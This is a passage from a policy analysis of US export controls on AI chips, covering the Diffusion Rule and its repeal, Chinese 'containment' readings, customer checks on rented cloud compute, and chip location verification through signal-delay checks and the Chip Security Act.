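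10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 58 days

Such a model was therefore still possible under the cap, but few countries could give one developer all their advanced chips for two months. CSIS thinks the cap was meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

The cap had exceptions. A company could buy up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. A company from a middle-tier country could install about 320,000 by the end of 2027 if it obtained trusted status, which required it to meet strict security standards and show that it was cutting its dependence on Chinese suppliers. Large American cloud companies could build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

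The rule would also require a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted published weights. CSIS warned that the exemption would push middle-tier countries towards open models, where Chinese developers are especially strong.

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as a compromise between three goals: controlling powerful AI, promoting American products, and gaining leverage over countries that might side with either the United States or China. The rule created leverage by letting a middle-tier government double its chip cap if it signed an agreement with Washington.

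### The repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The older controls on China stayed in place. Georgetown University's CSET counted more than 40 countries to which chip exports would still require licences.

The formal repeal came eighteen months later, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule replaces the country tiers with a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for certain American-linked buyers. It also restricts data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. BIS chose the five countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule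 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

### The draft of March 2026

In between, BIS drafted another worldwide licensing system. The most detailed Chinese account, by Yao Xu, secretary-general of CGAIG at Fudan University, and Li Chenyao, draws on reports by Bloomberg, Reuters and Axios. The draft had three bands based on the size of the purchase.

| | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Draft rule (March 2026) |
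|---|---|---|
| Main test | Buyer's country | Size of the purchase |
| Close US allies | Almost unrestricted | Licensed like other buyers |
| Small orders | Up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents (450 GB300s) a year without a licence | Under 1,000 GB300s, with lighter conditions |
| Large orders | National cap of about 13,200 GB300s; up to 84,400 for a trusted company | Prior approval from the US government |
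| Largest orders | No route for most of the world | Above 200,000 GB300s, with security assurances from the host government and "matching investment" in American AI |

The draft was in some respects more generous than the Diffusion Rule. Its limit for small orders was about twice as high, and a middle-tier country willing to accept the conditions could apply for a cluster that the rule would have prohibited. But the draft was stricter on allies, which lost their exemption.

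Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 percent and AMD's 2 percent on 5 March, the day Bloomberg reported the draft. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the president's position on export controls. The administration had withdrawn it by 13 March. On 16 March the Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data storage, models and applications.

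### "Chip containment" before the rule

The containment reading predates both plans. Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, set it out in 2023 in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* ("American chip containment of China from a geotechnological perspective"), which divides American policy into internal and external halves. Internally, Washington subsidises its own chip industry while tightening export controls and investment screening. Externally, it assembles a "chip alliance" with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, among others, so that China can't buy from them what it can't buy from the United States.

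Zhao thinks both halves are meant to widen the technological gap. His best evidence is a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that staying ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. Zhao treats the speech, which is hard to read as a statement about AI accidents, as a turning point.

He also predicted that the policy would face disputes within the American chip industry, conflict between the government and chip companies, and disagreement with allies. Two years later Nvidia and other companies lobbied against the Diffusion Rule, and countries in its middle tier complained about their treatment.

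### CICIR's reading of the repeal

CICIR (2025) argues that American containment of Chinese AI (对华AI遏压) has formally entered the "Trump 2.0 era" following the repeal, which some Western companies instead greeted as a loosening. The essay, by CICIR's technology and cybersecurity research team, was circulating within two days of the announcement.

CICIR's team organises the argument around two terms, 开源 ("open the source") and 截流 ("cut the flow"). They play on 开源节流, an old Chinese idiom about household finance that means opening new sources of income and economising on spending. The essay replaces 节 ("economise") with 截 ("cut off"), which sounds the same. An English translation from the newsletter Sinocism gives the two terms as "open source" and "diversion", which could make readers think of open-source software or smuggled chips. In the essay, opening the source means spreading American technology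 as widely as possible, while cutting the flow means stopping Chinese AI from spreading and weakening China's voice in global AI. CICIR's team says these policies together are meant to create a "de-Sinicised" (去中国化) AI ecosystem around the world.

On this reading, the Diffusion Rule failed because it hindered the first aim. CICIR's team reports that the Trump administration and companies such as Nvidia accepted that the rule could help keep technology from reaching China, but objected that it burdened American companies, damaged cooperation with allies and might push other countries towards China. The repeal removed an obstacle to American exports and left the controls on China in place.

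Later events supported the essay's point about spreading American technology. Two months after the essay, President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI, and the 2026 exports programme carries out that order. Officials have been open about this aim. *Future tech competition* (Huang and Guo, 2025), an essay for a think tank backed by the state newspaper *China Daily*, describes the same shift from a technology blockade to dominance of global markets. Its main example is the chip deals Trump concluded in the Gulf in May 2025, including one to supply 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to the Saudi company Humain. Huang and Guo think such deals tie Gulf capital to American technology and discourage investment in Chinese alternatives.

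CICIR's forecast that export controls on China would only increase under Trump has been less accurate. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, by considering applications from Chinese buyers case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions included third-party testing and a ban on military use. The November 2026 rule then tightened controls again by restricting the compute that Chinese companies can rent.

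### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS published new guidance on the day it announced the repeal. CICIR's team says the guidance is nominally about AI chips overseas but has a high "China content" (含华量). The first hard-line measure the team lists is BIS's claim that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates American export controls.

That claim relies on two provisions of American export law. One covers some foreign-made chips if American technology went into them. The other, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to deal in a controlled item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. BIS suspects that Chinese companies designed or made Ascend chips using American technology without the necessary licences. A data centre in Malaysia that knowingly uses such a chip could therefore break American law, even if neither the chip nor the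 company has ever been in the United States.

CICIR's wording matches the BIS announcement as quoted at the time in Global Times' *US claim of using Huawei AI chips ‘anywhere’ breaks its export controls* (2025). BIS was more cautious in the guidance document, where it warned that using the chips "risks violating" the rules and told companies to check with the supplier that all authorisations were in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS had also published an updated press release by 16 May, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). CICIR's version therefore overstates the legal position. It may not overstate the practical effect by much, since a company with American customers will often avoid a chip that carries this risk.

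China's Commerce Ministry responded by warning that anyone who implemented the American measures, or helped to, might violate China's law against foreign sanctions. Bishop (2025), in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*, points out that companies outside China could now break American law by using the chips and Chinese law by cooperating with the American government. He also thinks that American policymakers changed course partly because they saw China's opportunity to spread free models such as DeepSeek's around the world. This explanation, from an American observer, is close to CICIR's own.

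The Ascend guidance is the best evidence for the containment reading among these measures. Refusing to sell China an American chip at least keeps American hardware out of projects that Washington considers dangerous. Discouraging a third country from using a Chinese chip has no comparable benefit, because the same data centre can train the same model on Nvidia hardware. BIS can reply that it is enforcing the law against chips produced in violation of it, but that has little to do with AI safety.

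### Fudan's tier-by-tier analysis

Yao and Li of CGAIG mainly object that the March 2026 draft would give Washington power over other countries as well as China, whereas CICIR's team describes a campaign against China in which other countries are the battleground.

Yao and Li start with orders of fewer than 1,000 chips. The draft appeared to exempt small buyers, but they expect the exemption would have come with conditions, including customer checks and perhaps a device that tracks the chip. A European research institute with a few hundred chips could lose its exemption if it moved them or used them for an unapproved purpose. They conclude that the lightest tier would have brought even small, scattered buyers into an American regulatory network.

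In the middle tier, the buyer would have needed approval from Washington before it could seek a licence. If American officials could also inspect the data centre, Yao and Li write, it would stand on a country's own soil but increasingly resemble a US "enclave". Their example is Nscale, a British company that plans to supply Microsoft with compute from 200,000 GB300 chips. Every site it built in Europe would have come under American scrutiny. (An order slightly larger than Nscale's would have fallen in the top tier.)

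Yao and Li say the issue becomes openly political above 200,000 chips. The host government would have had to give strict security assurances, which they think could involve handing over sensitive information. The recipient would also have had to invest in American AI. They see this as a country exchanging capital and part of its digital sovereignty for permission to build a leading data centre.

They cite a precedent from the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In the same period the UAE accepted American security conditions, which included removing Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. The timing doesn't prove that Washington granted the licences in return for the investment. But the draft, as the press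 reported it, would have made investment a formal condition, so that part of the argument doesn't depend on guessing at American motives.

Yao and Li's account of the two lower tiers is weaker. They say that the exemptions would "most likely" take a certain form, that Washington "may" require monitoring, and that the middle tier "likely" copies an existing programme. In their summary, they drop most of these qualifications and state that the bottom tier monitors the flow of chips, the middle tier obtains commercial secrets, and the top tier draws in capital. BIS never published the text they are describing, and their claim about the bottom tier depends largely on their guess about tracking.

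### Washington as gatekeeper

Yao and Li conclude that the United States is making itself the gatekeeper of global AI infrastructure. In their view, it would design the chips, set the rules and collect the profits, while other countries would use American compute under those rules.

Western writers have said much the same. The Carnegie Endowment recommends a version of such licensing, and proposes that Washington use chips to press the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors. It also says the plan might fail because officials would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licence decisions, and don't have the staff for them. CSIS warned that countries that had tolerated American controls on China might reconsider once the controls applied to them.

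The gatekeeper argument still applies in part to the policy that followed the draft. Yao and Li expected three of the draft's ideas to influence later policy: tiers based on computing power, close oversight of chips after sale, and a link between access and investment. The November 2026 rule contains a compute threshold and requires new checks on data centres' customers. But its main test is whether a Chinese company will use the compute, and it sets no investment condition like the draft's.

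Yao and Li predict that American gatekeeping could split AI development into two camps, a closed one around the United States and another that has to develop independently. If access to American chips depends on political favour, a country that expects to lose it has a reason to pay for an alternative, even an inferior one.

Their essay offers little evidence that this is happening. A second camp would need a source of chips, and Bishop wrote in 2025 that China would be unable to make enough even for its own market for the next few years. The UAE, offered a choice, removed its Huawei equipment. CSIS thought middle-tier countries could instead build a modest set of AI technologies of their own and keep some distance from both powers. That seems at least as likely as two camps, because a government worried about depending on Washington also has reasons to worry about depending on Beijing.

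### The containment reading and the stated American aims

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the Diffusion Rule) cites national security and foreign policy in general terms as its reasons. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), the rule aimed to limit large clusters of chips to places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse, and to have the weights of advanced models stored securely abroad.

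The rule openly named China as one of the barred countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* lists completely restricting China's access to advanced compute and closed frontier models among the framework's goals, as the United States tries to preserve its lead over its main geopolitical rival. CSIS explains that Washington capped other countries' chips because it could not watch every data centre and wanted to reduce the surplus that might leak to China. CICIR's team therefore describes the policy on China's own access accurately and doesn't need to uncover a hidden motive.

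The aim of containing China explains the rule's effects on other countries less well. China was already cut off from the best chips before January 2025. Most of the new limits fell on countries such as India and Malaysia, and the risk of smuggling to China explains only some of them. The rule was also meant to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, which its supporters would have had reason to want even if no chips were smuggled to China. Containment explains the 2026 draft even less well, because matching investment would have taken money from allies and Gulf states without directly slowing Chinese AI.

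Yao and Li quote American critics to support their case, but the critics disagree with one another. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, comes closest to the Fudan view. He thought the draft's worldwide licence requirement was too broad and raised the concern that Washington wanted leverage over allies rather than security. But he also agreed that the draft could help keep the technology from spreading, and saw this as a benefit.

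The other critics wanted the administration to be tougher on China. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that the H200 sales could greatly increase a rival's compute and speed up its military modernisation. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security said the administration was conceding too much. These criticisms confirm that influential Americans want to hold China back, but they also show that the administration was, for a time, holding it back less than those analysts wanted.

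Yao and Li explain the sales by arguing that a complete ban would encourage foreign competitors to replace American chips, whereas a controlled supply of second-best chips could keep those competitors in the position of followers for a long time and at a lower cost. The theory is coherent and may well be partly right. But if refusing to sell chips and selling them both count as containment, it is hard to say what American policy would be evidence against it. A better test would be whether Washington ever accepts a limit on its own companies that it asks China to accept, and neither of the two plans contained such a limit.

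At least one Chinese institution has discussed these rules without polemic. On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS announced the repeal, CCID published a Chinese translation of the Diffusion Rule, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025). The translators' note lists the new controls and licence exceptions, describes the rule as meant to strengthen American control over advanced chips and models, and expresses the hope that the text will be useful to Chinese government departments. It does not use the word "containment". The neutral tone is weak evidence of CCID's opinion, because a translation calls for less argument than an essay, but officials evidently wanted to know how the rule worked as well as whom it was aimed at.

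### AI safety as a motive

CICIR explains the repeal in terms of competition, regulatory costs and alliances. The team does not consider whether anyone in Washington supported the Diffusion Rule because they feared what very powerful models might do. Zhao touches on safety in his 2023 article, but only by listing the "risks of AI governance" among the themes he says the United States uses to build a bloc of democracies.

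Yao and Li acknowledge security concerns, including the fear that chips might serve military purposes. They come closest to AI safety when discussing the top tier, where they write that a cluster of that size might be a gateway to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the full range of human abilities. They then go straight to what Washington would demand in exchange, without addressing who would supervise such a project, which someone worried about loss of control would want to know.

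The American texts partly explain this omission. The rule addressed AI misuse and the theft of model weights, which are real safety problems, but mainly as reasons to keep technology away from particular countries. American and allied companies could build clusters of any size on allied soil without first showing that their models were safe. A Chinese reader would find no limit on dangerous training in the system of tiers and caps that applied equally to the United States.

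Lu and Cai (2025), of Tongji University, describe American AI policy as stripped of ethical concerns and increasingly systematic in its use of sanctions in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The new stage of US-China AI rivalry in the Trump 2.0 period"). They still see considerable room for the United States and China to work together on AI safety governance, international standards and limiting the spread of AI weapons.

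## Customer checks for rented computing power

Export licences control where a chip goes, but its owner can still rent it out over the internet. A company in Shanghai can send its code and data to a data centre in Indonesia, train a model there and download the finished weights without importing any chips. American officials and legislators have responded with a 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers, a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, and the November 2026 rule on data centres abroad, which is the only one of the three in force.

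### Training on chips in another country

Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad on a large scale. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

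A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. If Tencent used all its rented chips for one training run at 40 percent of that speed, it would reach the American reporting threshold in about three months:

10^26 ÷ (15,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 7.4 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 86 days

Tan doubts that rentals as small as INF Tech's matter much, reasoning that 2,300 chips can adapt a frontier model but are far too few to train a new one. That may be too dismissive, because the same chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in under three weeks if they run at B200 speed.

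The Chinese term for this practice is 外训内推, meaning training abroad and running the finished model at home. The business magazine *Caijing* reported in August 2026 that many Chinese AI companies had settled on it as a compromise. A month earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of training on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. *鷹派狙擊南洋「後門」，國產AI無底洞現形*, a commentary by 金 on the Hong Kong site etnet, cites CAICT figures showing that Southeast Asia's main markets had 4.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and are expected to have more than 10 by 2030.

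### The 2024 proposal for American cloud providers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and for their resellers abroad. These companies would have had to:

- verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the people who ultimately own a corporate customer;
- keep the records for two years after an account closed;
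- tell the department when a foreign customer's training run could produce a large model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity.

The department could also have restricted or barred accounts from particular countries.

The identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021 against foreign hackers who rent American servers. The training reports came from Biden's Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The department took comments until April 2024 but apparently never issued a final rule. In May 2026, Tan still found that the government had taken few steps to restrict cloud access.

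This measure looks the most like a safety rule of the three. It covered British customers as well as Chinese ones, and it required large training runs to be reported rather than automatically refused. American customers were exempt, but American developers had to file a similar report under the executive order. Together, the two requirements would have covered most very large training runs on American clouds.

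### The Remote Access Security Act and the November 2026 rule

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. The Remote Access Security Act would authorise BIS to require licences for remote access and punish violations. BIS would have to write rules before any rentals were banned. The Act would also cover remote access to chips inside the United States, which controls on exports alone do not.

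The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and China to the annual defence bill, but the Act is not among the three named in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If the Act does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

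BIS issued its own rule in November without waiting for the Act. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. 金 converts this to about 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At 40 percent of full speed, 750 H200s would need about four months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the scale at which American states require safety reports. The rule therefore covers a great deal of ordinary commercial work far below that scale.

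The rule makes customer checks a condition of getting chips. A supplier has to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control its customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Nvidia has reportedly gone further and told customers it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

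BIS (2026) says the purpose is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip controls. Its announcement refers to national security in general terms and does not mention the danger of any particular kind of model.

The old law may not support the November rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It is also unsettled whether these rentals were already illegal. BIS maintains that its regulations have barred them since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), but Chinese companies had reason to think otherwise. As late as August, *Caijing* reported that renting chips in Southeast Asia did not in itself break American law, although blacklisted companies, users of deceptive shell companies and smugglers could face penalties.

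### A thin Chinese literature

Chinese research institutes have published little on customer checks. No Chinese law-journal article seems to examine the 2024 proposal or the Remote Access Security Act at length. Cai Cuihong of Fudan has warned, in general terms, against treating cloud services as a security matter. Most of the response to the November rule came within days, from ministries, business writers, lawyers and experts quoted in state media.

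The most substantial think-tank discussion is a few paragraphs in Yao and Li's CGAIG essay, which covers the withdrawn March 2026 draft and its tiers and predates the November rule. They point out that BIS guidance already calls for detailed checks even on small buyers. A customer may have to show that it was in business before October 2022 (to rule out new shell companies), explain where its money comes from, and establish whether its ultimate owner has links to China or another embargoed country.

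Yao and Li also use an example that helps the American case. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, became one of the largest buyers of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia in under three years. According to press reports that they cite, it bought chips through subsidiaries in Malaysia, installed them in local data centres and rented the computing power to customers abroad. Yao and Li say this exploits grey areas in the American rules, and they don't defend it. They expect such workarounds to continue because demand is strong and customers can use virtual private networks and complex routing to conceal themselves.

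American specialists share some of these doubts. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that sellers collect a customer's registration details, owners, directors and intended use, then screen them against government blacklists. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium. It can screen customers before a sale but can't monitor what happens afterwards, and customers with complicated corporate structures can get past it if the screening database is incomplete.

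The most precise Chinese reading of the November rule comes from the law firm AnJie Broad. Its *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) ("The scope and limits of BIS's restrictions on overseas cloud computing power") tells Chinese companies that some foreign rentals, such as those of less powerful chips, don't need an American licence. But a company in a third country that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese client may be covered, so the checks have to establish who ordered the training and who receives the model. The firm also finds it unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all the relevant customers of a data centre together. It never uses the word "containment", and remarks that leaving overseas rentals entirely unregulated could create a gap in American chip controls.

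Other writers read the rule as containment. *中国不能把自己的AI产业建成英伟达的海外客户* (2026) ("China cannot build its AI industry into an overseas customer of Nvidia"), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, calls the rule a new stage in a compute blockade. The commentators argue that Washington now wants to control who uses a chip's computing power as well as who buys the chip. They recommend more domestic chips and more efficient training rather than a fairer system of checks, but admit that Chinese chips still lag in the networking and software needed for large clusters.

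These texts object to discrimination, host countries' loss of control over data, and the exposure of commercial secrets. Reciprocity would address some of these objections better than others.

### Discrimination against Chinese customers

Chen Hong of East China Normal University points to the exemption for certain American companies that buy chips for the five countries BIS considers risky. In the Global Times article *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, he argues that the exemption shows a concern for American commercial interests and technological dominance as well as security. China's Commerce Ministry objects that Washington is interfering in normal business between Chinese and foreign companies, and it threatens countermeasures.

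The rule treats customers unequally. As AnJie Broad explains, it depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not on the nationality of founders or staff. A Chinese company may need a licence to train a harmless translation model when an American company with a far more dangerous project does not. BIS can answer that it wants to deny compute to a rival and never claimed to rank models by danger, but this largely concedes the Chinese point.

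Chen attributes the rule to containment, but also to domestic political pressure and a power struggle between departments. BIS stated in its own announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which gives his explanation some support.

A reciprocal rule could remove this objection if its requirements depended on the size of the training run. Both governments would require their cloud providers to identify every large customer, domestic or foreign, and to report the same kinds of runs. A Chinese ban on American renters would be formally symmetrical but have little effect, since American companies have little need for Chinese chips.

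### Control over data in host countries

Yao and Li feared inspections that could let American officials examine a foreign data centre's servers and read its operating logs to check that nobody had rented the chips to Chinese organisations. They think such inspections would threaten the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. Chen similarly says the November rule turns American export controls into extraterritorial control over the world's digital infrastructure. Tan, an American analyst, also expects Southeast Asian governments to object.

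So far those governments have been fairly accommodating. Zeng Lei (2026), in an article on the rule's effects on investment in Southeast Asia, reports that Singapore is seeking trusted access to the chips, Indonesia has promised to implement the rule, and Malaysia is considering a law requiring data centres to disclose their operators and chip imports. Their dependence on American chips may explain much of this. Zeng also expects cloud providers to bear the cost of the checks and lenders to reconsider loans to data centres whose customers include ByteDance and Tencent.

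A reciprocal rule between Washington and Beijing would not remove the objection and could make matters worse, since Malaysia might then have to admit Chinese inspectors as well as American ones. To remove it, the host government would need to carry out the checks itself and decide what to share. Malaysia's possible disclosure law would be a start, although Washington would still have to trust the results.

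### Exposure of commercial secrets

Yao and Li expected that under the March draft, data centres would have to disclose their purpose, business model, the customers renting their compute and even the architecture of the models. A provider that refused would be unlikely to get chips, while one that complied might lose its customers' trust. The November rule creates part of this dilemma by treating a refusal to provide information as a warning sign, but it focuses on who the customers are and how much compute they get.

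Tan writes that American surveillance law lets the government collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers, and that Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries for this reason. Some Americans see this access as a reason to let the rentals continue, since it may let intelligence agencies observe Chinese AI development.

Reciprocal checks would still expose information, but on both sides. American developers would be unlikely to welcome Chinese officials reading their plans, so each side would have an incentive to ask for less. A check on a compute limit requires the customer's identity and the amount of capacity it rented, neither of which reveals the model's architecture. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors accredited by BIS could examine how much capacity a provider supplies to its customers. A reciprocal version would need auditors whom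 both governments accept.

### China's own real-name rules

Identity checks on internet users are routine in China. Since 2017 the Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to obtain a user's real identity before providing internet access, telephone service or messaging, and to refuse anyone who won't give it. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, explicitly extends the requirement to cloud services and server hosting. A foreign company that rents servers from a provider in China must therefore identify itself.

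Neither Yao and Li nor the experts in Global Times compare these checks with China's own identification laws. Their complaint is about checks that Washington imposes on data centres in other countries. They don't claim that asking cloud customers who they are is improper in itself, a claim the comparison would weaken. China's laws apply to services within its own jurisdiction, make identification a condition of service for everyone, and do not reserve computing power for customers from favoured countries.

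A reciprocal system could build on the real-name rules, which already require Chinese cloud providers to know who their customers are. The providers' billing records should also show how much capacity each customer rents. A duty to report large training runs would be new. Sharing those reports with Washington would be harder, because China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement agencies without official approval.

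## Verifying the location of AI chips

Export licences and customer checks rely on documents, which smugglers can forge. Inspections can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. The scheme allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. A replica may fool an inspector who reads labels, but only the real chip can produce the correct response to a cryptographic challenge. The leading method of location verification sends such challenges to chips over the internet and times the responses.

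### How a delay check works

A chip could instead report its own position by GPS. IAPS rejects this as the main method because GPS signals may not reach inside a data centre and faking them costs as little as $200. Reports of nearby phone masts or wifi routers also depend on insecure infrastructure, and the chip would usually need an antenna. Timing is less precise but much harder to fake:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
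2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip. Nobody can record the reply in advance, because the number is new each time.
4. The server converts the time that has passed into the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Suppose a company has a licence to send chips to Singapore, where there is a landmark server. A chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge left. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and this one had to go there and back:

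maximum distance = 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply, so the chip in the example can't be in mainland China. It could still be in Indonesia.

| Reply arrives within | Greatest distance from Singapore | Still possible | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Johor Bahru | Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta |
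| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta | Bangkok, mainland China |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | Bangkok, Hainan | Shanghai, Beijing |

A cheat can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. IAPS warns that a sophisticated cheat could use dark fibre (private cable without the usual congestion and detours) to reply faster than expected. This would mislead a check calibrated on ordinary internet delays, but not the calculation above, which already assumes a direct cable with no delays. Even a radio signal, travelling at the full speed of light, could cover only 1,500 km each way in the same time.

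The signature is the more vulnerable part. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could install the key on a computer in Singapore, which would respond promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

The equipment mostly exists already. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that modern AI chips can already prove their identity cryptographically, and that a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. IAPS thinks a software system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer also cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is small beside the value of chips smuggled to China in 2024, which Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by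 an American advocacy group, puts at $5–7 billion.

### What the delay can't reveal

A delay check doesn't identify who is using a chip. The chips that Tencent rents in Japan would pass every check, because they are where their seller says they are. The check also reveals nothing about the model being trained.

Location verification works only once a chip is running and connected, so it can't track chips while they are being shipped from the factory to a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald list this as its main limitation. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and sends them on to China. A chip smuggled this way might never respond to a location check while in Malaysia. The missing response would still tell investigators which chip to look for and who had bought it, but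 by then the shell company may have disappeared.

The precision of location verification depends on the landmark servers used. IAPS gives a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km. The Center for AI Safety says about 50 miles (80 km), which would require a reply in under a millisecond and therefore a nearby server. It is much easier to tell Malaysia from China than to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait, a distinction that could matter because the two countries could have different licensing terms.

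Despite these limits, Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and non-invasive. They also rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but call them invasive. They suggest running delay checks continuously and sending people or requesting video only when something looks wrong.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A bipartisan group of eight House members followed with their own version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. An amended draft from that July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed a year and accepted several methods:

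- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips;
- delay checks through a landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce finds can establish location with significant confidence.

A data centre without an internet connection could comply through audits. Licence holders would also have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

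One clause in the draft is central to the argument about backdoors. It says that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to mandate location verification in hardware, or to require a mechanism that undermines a chip's cybersecurity or may hinder its functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A kill switch disables a device remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area.)

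The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may have disagreed. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said company representatives told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

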